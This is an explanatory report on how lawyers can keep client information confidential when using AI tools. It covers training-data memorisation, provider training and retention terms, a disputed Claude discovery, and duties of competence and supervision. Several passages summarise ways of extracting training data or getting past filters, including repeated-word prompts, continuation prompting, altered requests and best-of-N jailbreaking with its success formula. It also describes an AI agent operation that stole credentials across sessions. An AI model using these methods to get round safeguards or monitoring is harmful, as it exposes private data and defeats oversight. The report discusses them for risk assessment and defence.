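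Training a model on a client's file is very different from storing the file. A log contains a copy of the text, which an employee can find, read and delete. In training, a computer processes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the computer slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct one more likely. After trillions of tokens, the effect of one client's file is spread across the whole model, where nobody can look the file up or reliably remove it.

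Most of these adjustments teach the model something general, such as how leases are usually worded. The exception is memorisation, in which the model learns a particular passage well enough to reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce such a passage. Researchers typically give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it continues with the original words.

The chance of reproducing a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in it:

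P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model assigns an average probability of 0.99 to each token in a 50-token passage, or a little under 40 words, it has a 60% chance of reproducing the whole passage. At 0.9 the chance is about one in 200, and at 0.5 it is about one in a thousand trillion. A model can therefore predict the words of a document quite well and still almost never reproduce it, but the chance rises steeply once the model has been trained on the same words often enough.

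### How much models repeat

Early experiments showed that training data could be extracted from language models. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 pieces of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, checked the 1,800 that looked most like memorised material, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. Some came from a single document, though a document can repeat the same line many times. Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of that data for about $200.

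Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. This is reassuring for most client files, which a lawyer uploads once or twice.

More recently, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested models on whole books. They split the books into passages, gave several downloadable models the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the internet, which probably explains most of the difference.

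Commercial chatbots have filters meant to stop them from reproducing their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them by asking for the opening of a book and then repeatedly asking the model to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards with many altered versions of the request. GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and stopped after 4%. All four models are now old. Larger models have tended to memorise more, so the newest may have memorised more text, though their filters may also be better.

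A model can memorise only a limited amount of information. John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and estimated that each could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same ratio holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, it could memorise about 31 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, about two thousand times as much. The extrapolation is rough because the largest model in the study had only 1.5 billion parameters, but a large model clearly cannot retain most of its training data.

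A client's file is more obscure than *Sandman Slim*, and far more obscure than Harry Potter. A later user also won't have the file's first 50 tokens, unless that user is an opponent who already holds part of the document. And a stranger who gets a takeover price out of a chatbot can't easily tell whether it came from the training data or was made up. So an ordinary document that is entered once probably has a very low chance of leaking word for word through training.

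There are some reasons for caution. These experiments used books and web pages, but providers may use conversations at a different stage of training, where a model could be trained on the same text several times. Lawyers also re-enter documents as they revise them, so a long negotiation could put fifty near-identical drafts of one contract into the tool. And the experiments looked for exact or nearly exact copies, but a paraphrase can also harm a client, for example by revealing to a competitor that a process works at low temperature.

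Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have focused too much on this kind of leak. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting conversations by cryptography and similar means. Far fewer looked at AI agents passing on the contents of private files they can access. A count of papers does not show which danger is greater, but the point applies well to the committee's example of a leak inside a firm.

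That leak can happen even if the model has memorised nothing and the provider has promised never to train on the firm's data. Many firms now connect an AI tool to their document system so that it can use passages from old files in its answers. If the tool does not apply the firm's ethical walls, a lawyer who asks for a model price-adjustment clause may get one from a secret merger that other lawyers at the firm are handling. To prevent this, the firm has to restrict which files the tool can search for each user.

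A firm can also build a self-learning tool itself by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on the firm's own documents. The firm may run the same files through the model several times, which makes the model more likely to memorise them. It could then reveal their contents to any lawyer who uses it. The committee's warning about tools "used exclusively by lawyers at the same firm" applies better to this case than to an ordinary chatbot subscription.

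The committee therefore overstated how likely training is to leak a secret, but its rule has a better justification. A client who hires a lawyer implicitly accepts the disclosures that the work requires. Training the provider's next model does nothing for the client's case, and the client cannot undo it afterwards. So a client who was not asked has probably not agreed to it, even if the model never reproduces the text.

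### Who trains on what

If an outside company provides the tool, the next question is whether that company may train on the text. The table gives the defaults. The consumer terms are from autumn 2025, mostly as Mireshghallah and Li recorded them. The terms for Google's and Microsoft's business products are also from 2025, and OpenAI's business terms are from 2026.

| Provider | Consumer accounts | Business accounts and API |
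|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out, including on ChatGPT Plus | Does not train unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user leaves the training setting on (Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those plans) | Does not train by default |
| Google | Trains on free users' Gemini conversations by default | Does not train on Workspace or paid API data; may use data from the free API |
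| Microsoft | Trains on consumer Copilot conversations in many countries unless the user opts out | Does not train its foundation models on Microsoft 365 Copilot data |

Branded legal tools usually rely on an API, a connection through which a customer's own software sends text to the model. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer agrees, and it lists data from each of the API's 28 services as not used for training. OpenAI makes the same promise for its Enterprise, Business, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

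Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's 2025 policy change required users to opt in to training on their conversations or to opt out. Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude’s policy with new data training choices* refers to users who "opt in", while Mireshghallah and Li call it an opt-out. Anthropic asked every consumer user to choose by 28 September 2025, but it had already set the switch to allow training, so anyone who clicked through without reading agreed. Anthropic keeps the conversations of users who allow training for up to five years, against 30 days for most users who refuse. The change did not affect Claude for Work, Claude Gov, Claude for Education or access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, all of which have separate contracts.

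A setting like this is poor evidence that even the user has given informed consent. When the user is a lawyer, the client has made no choice. A lawyer who leaves the setting on lets the provider train on the client's confidential information, which only the client can authorise under Opinion 512.

Several exceptions make the defaults less protective than they look, and feedback is the easiest to overlook. At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides a consumer's opt-out, and Mireshghallah and Li report that Anthropic may keep the conversation for up to ten years. They add that choosing between two answers offered by a chatbot can have a similar effect. Anthropic's 2025 guidance for business customers also made an exception for conversations they submitted as feedback. An associate who gives a summary a thumbs-up can therefore hand over the whole file. A firm should switch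 off the feedback buttons if the product allows it, and otherwise tell staff not to use them.

Providers also make exceptions for content that their systems flag as a possible breach of their rules. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic could use flagged conversations to improve its detection of misuse, including by training the models that its safety staff use, even if the user had refused other training. This matters particularly to criminal lawyers, because an accurate summary of the evidence in a bomb-making case closely resembles content that a provider would want to flag.

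Business customers can also give up their protection. OpenAI lets the administrator of an API account share its data for training, and has at times offered free usage in return. A developer might accept that offer to save money without knowing that the account handles client files. With Google's API, a developer might know about the client files but not realise that Google can use them, because the free version looks the same as the paid one to a programmer. In its 2025 terms, Google reserved the right to use what customers sent through the free version to improve its products, and told them not to send anything confidential.

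These terms apply only to the company that wrote them. OpenAI warns in its documentation that when a model sends data to an outside service, that service's own policies govern what happens to the data. A lawyer who buys a branded tool therefore also needs the seller to promise not to train on client information, because the seller could train its own model even if it uses an API that excludes training.

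For most lawyers, the practical choice is a business account that excludes training, with feedback and data sharing turned off. On the narrow reading of Opinion 512, such a tool is not self-learning, so the lawyer does not need consent on that ground but still has to consider how sensitive the document is. On a consumer account with training left on, the lawyer needs consent on either reading, and there seems to be little reason to ask for it when a safer account costs so little.

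### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

Even a careful customer has to take the provider's word that it does not train on the data. A scientific dispute in autumn 2026 showed how hard that is to check. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described how about 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for unusual enzymes. After 21 hours, they had found one in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, though nobody yet knows what the new system does.

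Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzyme system that had been announced as Claude's discovery. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and the new finding matched the team's work. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", but had published nothing about them. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three of those years.

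Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the enzymes on a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. In an interview published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that extensions also let Claude reach parts of his research environment, including the team's Slack messages and the Google Drive that held its projects. A connection like that can expose colleagues' work as well as the user's. A law firm that connected its document system in the same way could expose every client's files at once, but the consent rule assumes that a lawyer decides about one client's information at a time.

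Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Mestre's first concern, that the team's information "was used to train future versions of the models". He later told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of taking the work deliberately and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that human experts had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied. Sabah's headline called the discovery "stolen", which is a stronger claim than anything he said in the interview.

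Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point offers little reassurance, because the Copenhagen team had not published its work. The third would rule out a biologist at Anthropic reading Mestre's chats. That claim would be more reassuring if the lab were separate from the people who train the models, but Anthropic's announcement describes "a single team" that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. The team may still have no access to transcripts, but an outsider can't confirm this.

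The second point is the important one, and it is surprisingly broad. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on conversations when the user's setting permits. The statement may still be true, because the company may not have used that permission or may have meant only the models that ran this search. The terms allowed training on Mestre's chats if he had a consumer account with the setting on, but generally not if he had turned it off or had a business account. Either way, the terms do not show what Anthropic did.

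The usual tests for memorisation would not settle the question either. Mestre worries that Claude had learned where to look, and a model can pick up such a hint without being able to reproduce his drafts. Researchers can also test whether a particular document was in a model's training data by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar text it has never seen. But Morris and colleagues concluded that, for models trained on very large data sets, these tests are unreliable on an average document. To answer the question, someone independent would have to search Anthropic's training data, and someone would have to compare the result with research that the Copenhagen team has not yet shared.

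There are innocent explanations. Other scientists knew of these enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems", and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Mestre pointed out that the agents had a fairly narrow biological task and a data set that experts had already prepared. Two groups working in those conditions could easily find the same pattern independently. On the public evidence, that seems likelier than a leak through training, but the evidence is thin and Anthropic holds most of the information that would strengthen it.

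Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). In his interview with Anadolu Ajansı, which Sabah republished, he asked AI companies for explicit consent instead of unclear defaults, a clear separation between the data a model uses to answer and the data that trains it, and auditable controls over connected services. The first request is close to what Opinion 512 already requires of lawyers. Only the provider can arrange the other two, and a lawyer's client is even less able to insist on them than Mestre was, because he chose the tool and could read its terms.

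## What AI providers keep, for how long, and who can read it

Even a provider that never trains on a client's text usually keeps a copy for a while. The copy matters for confidentiality because the provider's staff may be able to read it, someone could steal it, and a court could order the provider to hand it over. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their rules on these copies in 2026, so a law firm that last read the terms in 2025 may be wrong about what happens to its files.

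### What OpenAI stores

According to OpenAI's API documentation, all use of the API produces abuse monitoring logs by default. These can contain prompts and answers, along with metadata such as the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories like harmless or suspicious. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

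The number of documents in a log is roughly the number sent each day multiplied by the days the provider keeps them. If a firm sends 200 documents a day and the provider keeps each for 30 days, the log holds about 6,000 at any time, and a thief who got in once could take them all.

OpenAI also stores what it calls application state, the data a feature needs in order to work. How long it keeps this data depends on the endpoint, the address to which a developer sends a particular kind of request. The endpoint for transcribing audio stores nothing. The Responses endpoint, which a developer can use to put questions to a model, keeps its data for at least 30 days by default. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them, and so do vector stores, the indexes that let a model search a customer's documents. OpenAI takes 30 days to remove a deleted vector store from its servers. If a developer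 tests a tool with real client files and forgets to delete them, they could stay on OpenAI's servers for years.

The prompt cache is less of a worry. For each token in a prompt, the model calculates a set of numbers that it needs to process the tokens that follow. If the next request begins with the same text, such as a 30-page lease with a new question at the end, the provider can save time by reusing those numbers. OpenAI may keep them for up to 24 hours, encrypted, on the machine that calculated them. They are not readable text, but someone with access to the model could in principle reconstruct the words from them.

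### What zero data retention leaves in place

Zero data retention (ZDR), which requires OpenAI's approval, keeps the content of prompts and answers out of the abuse monitoring logs. It also turns off storage at the Responses endpoint, even if a developer's software requests it. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps this content out of the logs but does not stop the storage of application state. Neither option is available on consumer plans. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the ZDR controls do not apply to Free, Go, Plus and Pro users.

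ZDR does not cover the whole API either. Only 13 of the 28 endpoints in OpenAI's list are eligible, and the other 15 may still store application state when ZDR is on. The ineligible ones include uploaded files, vector stores, fine-tuning and batches, which process requests in bulk. A batch would be the obvious way to review the 40,000 emails in a bribery investigation, but OpenAI would keep the batch data until somebody deleted it. A lawyer who had told the client that the provider keeps nothing would be wrong, even with the firm's ZDR agreement in force. The firm could avoid this by sending the emails individually to an eligible endpoint.

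Some endpoints eligible for "zero data retention" still store data briefly, so the term is not quite accurate. OpenAI keeps audio answers for an hour and keeps answers that a model prepares in the background for about ten minutes. This is unlikely to trouble a client.

The exception for child abuse material applies whatever the customer has agreed. OpenAI scans images and files when customers upload them, and if a classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for its staff to examine. US law requires providers to report apparent child abuse material. The exception will affect few lawyers, but it might affect a paediatrician, because classifiers sometimes mistake medical photographs for abuse material. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had flagged two fathers who had photographed their young sons' infections for a doctor.

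ZDR also covers only the provider's own systems, not MCP servers, which are outside services that give a model access to something like a database or a calendar. If the model searches a legal database for cases similar to the client's, the search terms may reveal the client's situation, and the database company may keep them.

### Why providers want to keep text

Providers already screen each request for misuse as it arrives, and they can do this without storing anything. Misuse is harder to catch when each request looks innocent on its own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example that Axios published. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An IT manager might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for a break-in.

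Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each version has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N versions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a filter stops 99.5% of individual requests (an invented figure), an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A system that could analyse all 500 requests together would easily detect the pattern.

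Real attacks have also spread across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a September report by Anthropic on an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Anthropic has also seen criminals use its business customers' stolen credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary, so the provider has to compare the requests with the customer's usual activity.

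### The changes of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, and classed both as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier ones and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default, wherever the customer buys access. Retention for consumer accounts did not change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

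The new rule mattered most to businesses with ZDR. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) explained that the rule overrode their existing agreements for any traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. They could keep ZDR by staying with older models. A firm that wanted both ZDR and the new models had to use separate workspaces, since ZDR is not available in any workspace that can reach a Covered Model.

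A law firm might also have come under the rule without choosing to. Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch its product to a model of this class overnight. The seller of a legal tool could therefore have upgraded its model and started a 30-day log of client files without the firm's knowledge, unless their contract prevented it.

Many customers refused to use the models on these terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests of Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private test questions. In a risk report in August, Anthropic said it had expected the retention requirement to be unpopular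 but believed it was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI took advantage of this on 19 August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across requests while OpenAI continued to offer zero data retention. The next day, the press reported that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the retained data themselves.

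Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and said it had worked with more than 100 customers on the design. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR). This option covers only their own internal business applications, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it.

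The 30-day retention requirement is still the default, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped it is overstated. Anthropic applied the requirement to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 when it released them on 9 November. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option has never included the Mythos models.

EFS reached public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec listed EFS as available on Anthropic's developer platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Anthropic had also promised support for Claude Enterprise, its product for whole organisations, but Pogorelec did not list it. A firm whose lawyers use Claude's ordinary chat window is probably still subject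 to standard retention.

### Where the text sits and who can read it

Under Anthropic's standard rule for Covered Models, the text is stored on Anthropic's systems or, for customers who buy through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, in Amazon's or Google's cloud. Automated systems scan it. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the conversations by default, and that a small set of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled process, for example when the systems flag something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* puts the limit for flagged content at two years.

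Some customers can add their own encryption key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer controls the key and that the customer's cloud company records every operation Anthropic performs with it. A firm can then see when Anthropic used the key without relying on Anthropic's own log.

EFS puts prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's own keys. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Anthropic's software, or the cloud company's in the Amazon and Google versions, scans the stored text for patterns, but staff at these companies cannot read it. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers, for the customer's security team to investigate.

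Anthropic describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as "each opt-in", so customers have to choose each one separately. A firm that turned on only the storage might wrongly assume it had also ruled out human review. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. The customer also has to deal with the alerts, which is reasonable for a bank with a security department but a lot to ask of a ten-lawyer firm.

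OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar. With ZDR, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems check it for patterns. OpenAI has been clearer than Anthropic about what it learns from these checks. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff do not see the text unless the customer shares it to appeal.

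Appealing a suspension could be awkward for a lawyer. Suppose OpenAI suspends a criminal defence firm because software wrongly flags the firm's summaries of a hacking case as an attack. The easiest way to correct the mistake would be to show OpenAI the prompts, but they contain client information, so the firm would need the client's permission or another ground under Rule 1.6. The firm might have to remain suspended in the meantime.

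OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw ZDR for a model from particular customers, if it notifies them in writing beforehand. Its documentation describes two replacements. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and people may review it only if the law requires. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. Moving a customer to Safety Retention must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but OpenAI gives no such condition for Private Retention. A firm with ZDR should therefore make sure that the notice would reach someone who could stop lawyers from using the model.

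| Arrangement | Where the text sits | When the provider's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | Anthropic's systems, or the Amazon or Google cloud | Through a controlled process, for example after a flag |
| EFS with every option on | The customer's cloud storage | Never |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Infrastructure the customer controls | If the customer shares it |
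| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | If the law requires |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, flagged text only | After a flag |

OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images applies to all three of its arrangements.

These designs depend on a distinction between a company's staff and its software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that software has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. A company that can change the software could presumably make it copy the text. At the time of that analysis, neither company had explained how it prevented this or published an independent audit. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper.

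Two technical ways to narrow the gap are confidential computing and remote attestation, which Tetali discussed in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor's memory, which even the machine's owner cannot inspect. Remote attestation lets the customer check, through a signature from the hardware, which program is running there. With both, a law firm could be confident that the scanner sends out only a category and a severity. But somebody still has to examine the program, and examine it again after each update. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

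### Google and Microsoft

Under their 2025 terms, Google and Microsoft also kept business customers' text to check for misuse, but the rules varied by product. Microsoft could store prompts sent to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud for up to 30 days, and authorised employees could review suspicious ones. Approved customers could have this switched off. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Outlook, had no human review for abuse. It kept a history of prompts and answers in the customer's Microsoft 365 account, where the customer's administrator could decide when to delete them.

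Google kept text from its paid Gemini API for 55 days. On Vertex AI, its platform for cloud customers, it cached text for up to 24 hours unless the customer turned caching off. It also kept Vertex AI prompts for 30 days if the model used Google Search.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* contrasts the AI companies with the large cloud companies, on the expectation that the cloud companies will not look at customers' data without a warrant or similar legal process. That expectation may be fair for ordinary cloud storage, but it fits the cloud companies' AI services less well, since Azure's terms allowed employees to read flagged prompts without any court involvement.

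Buying a model through a cloud company can still be better for confidentiality. If a hospital already keeps its records with Amazon and uses Claude through Bedrock, no additional company holds its patient data, because the retained text stays with Amazon.

### Whether the monitoring is worth the copy

Retention protects people outside the conversation. A model that can help attackers break into 50 organisations can also help them break into law firms and hospitals and take whole archives. A month of prompts in a guarded log may be a smaller risk to client secrets overall. The customer also benefits directly if the monitoring catches a thief using its credentials, or an agent doing something that nobody asked for. According to Forrester, Anthropic told customers that seeing more traffic would also reduce false alarms. Criminal lawyers are especially exposed to these.

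But a professional's duty is to a particular client, who gains little from the monitoring and bears the risk of a copy being kept. The provider decides what counts as suspicious, and its reviewers, however careful, have no duty to the client. The files flagged for review may well be the most sensitive ones. It is also hard to justify a period of exactly 30 days. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't claim that detection needs 30 days specifically.

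Some of the objections are weaker. Willing writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, but the GDPR covers only personal data and allows companies to store it if they have a legal basis and proper safeguards. Forrester notes that the 30-day window matches a White House framework for sharing new models with the government, and suggests that monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". This suggestion is speculative because the framework covers access to models, not to customers' prompts.

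Neither side has much evidence. Anthropic has described attacks that spread across sessions, but its announcement gives no figure for how many it stopped only because it had kept the text. Forrester and Willing name no case in which client information leaked from these logs. Anthropic also weakened its claim that retention is essential by letting eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR from September. It could reply that it lowered the risk by choosing those customers and limiting them to internal use, but it had worried about stolen credentials at this kind of company.

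If EFS and Private Safety Processing work as described, they keep most of the benefit of monitoring and remove most of the harm to confidentiality. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that the copy in the customer's cloud is still mandatory. This is true, and an opponent in litigation might ask the firm for that copy. But the firm already keeps the client's documents on its own systems under a duty to guard them, so adding a copy there is a much smaller change than placing one with another company. The greater drawback is that only eligible businesses can use these arrangements. A solo lawyer with an ordinary business account will probably have to accept 30 days of retention and possible human review.

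### Running a model on the deployer's own machines

A deployer can avoid storage by the provider by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and running it on its own computers. No outside company then receives the text, so the deployer doesn't depend on a provider's retention policy, which the provider could change.

The main limit on running a model on the firm's own computers is memory. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes, which is far more than an office computer has. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 35 gigabytes and fits on a powerful workstation, with some loss of quality. Smaller models run on a good laptop, but they are less capable than the best hosted models. The firm also has to install them, keep them updated and secure the machine. The software may save a history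 of prompts, which the firm should find and either protect or turn off. Connecting the model to a web search sends text outside the firm.

A firm can also use a local model to prepare text for a hosted one. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal details. A firm could run it on the bakery's lease and send only the masked version to a stronger model. This is quicker than masking by hand, but someone should check the result because the filter can miss unusual names. Masking would not make the whistleblower's interview notes safe to send, but a modest model on the lawyer's own computer could probably summarise them.

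## Technological competence and supervision of AI tools

Client information can leak because of small choices, such as which account a lawyer uses or whether a feedback button is switched on. The American rules on competence require each lawyer to know that these choices matter, and the rules on supervision extend that duty to the people who run the firm.

### What a lawyer has to understand

The American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to have the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Under Comment 8 to the rule, they should keep up with changes in the law and its practice, and in 2012 the ABA added the words "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Robert Ambrogi, a legal journalist, has counted about 40 states that have adopted the amended comment in some form. A few states also require technology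 training, including Florida (three hours every three years) and North Carolina (one hour a year).

The comment doesn't specify how much a lawyer needs to know. In Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's ethics committee asked for a "reasonable understanding" of the capabilities and limits of the particular AI tool. Lawyers need not become experts and can rely on someone who knows the tool better, but they must keep their knowledge up to date. To protect confidentiality, the committee expects every lawyer to read the tool's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who has, to learn who can see information entered into the tool.

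A lawyer needs to know whether her ChatGPT account allows training on client files before she can competently share them, though she can use the tool competently without knowing how a model predicts the next word. A fair test is whether she could tell the client where the document went, how long it will stay there and who might read it.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides competence into two duties. Lawyers must understand a tool's capabilities, data sources and risks before using it, and they must apply their own judgment to its output. The bar also expects lawyers to reassess a tool periodically, because updates can change it, and before giving it a new kind of task.

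Checking every answer in full would often take as long as doing the work by hand. The ABA committee therefore accepts testing on a sample. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts can first compare some summaries with the originals, and need not read the whole set if those are accurate. The committee gives no sample size, but a little statistics helps. If a tool gets a fraction p of documents wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen documents contain no mistakes is

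(1 − p)ⁿ

If the lawyer in the bribery investigation checks 50 of the 40,000 emails and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%, which could still mean some 2,300 misread emails. If she checks 300 and finds none, the limit falls to about 1%, or 400 emails. At a minute each, checking 300 emails takes five hours, while checking all of them would take about 670. Whether up to 400 mistakes would be acceptable depends on the consequences of misreading the email that proves the bribe.

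### When refusing AI could be incompetent

A lawyer who refuses to use AI could also breach the duty of competence. The ABA committee thought it "conceivable" that lawyers will eventually have to use AI to do certain tasks competently, as the tools develop and become more widely available. Until then, it says lawyers should know enough about the relevant tools to make an informed choice about whether to use them, taking the client's interests and objectives into account.

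Both of those developments have largely happened since the committee wrote in 2024, but bar associations have generally not required lawyers to use AI. Alabama's state bar only encourages them to use it, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

Negligence law has a precedent for going further. In 1932 Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A client could make a similar argument against a lawyer who refused to let any software search the 40,000 emails and then missed the crucial one.

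Some clients already insist on AI. In Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), the lawyer Cathy Gellis finds it alarming that many in-house lawyers say they will hire only firms that use it. She points out that such a firm might use a tool that exposes the company's secrets, so the in-house lawyers may be neglecting their duties to their employer. This is a good objection to a blanket demand for AI, but a weaker one when a client asks for a particular tool on suitable terms. Clients can also limit or forbid the use of AI, and California's bar tells lawyers to follow such instructions.

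Confidentiality is a good reason to refuse a particular AI account, but it is becoming a poor reason to refuse AI altogether. A lawyer who will not send confidential emails to a provider can run a model on the firm's own computers. She may decide that the model is too weak for the job, but she should consider this option first.

Under Opinion 512, lawyers may not bill a client for time spent learning a tool they will use regularly, so the firm usually has to pay for that time. They may bill for it if the client asked for a specific tool that the lawyers did not know.

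### Firm policies and staff training

Model Rule 5.1 requires a firm's partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. Rule 5.3 requires the same for staff who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and secretaries. A supervising lawyer is personally responsible for someone else's breach if they order or approve it, or if they learn of it in time to limit the damage and do nothing.

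The ABA committee reads these rules as requiring clear policies on permitted uses of AI, and training on the tools' limits and the secure handling of data. California's bar asks for much the same, and expects firms to update their policies and training as the technology changes. Neither says the policy must be in writing, but an unwritten policy is hard to teach, and a firm would struggle to prove after a leak that it had one.

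A useful policy can be short. It should name the approved tools and the type of account, list the documents that staff must not put into them, and give staff someone to ask. A policy that only forbids "public AI tools" leaves a paralegal guessing whether a paid ChatGPT Plus account is public. If a firm bans AI, its staff may use their personal accounts instead, where the default settings for training on user data are worse and the firm has no contract with the provider.

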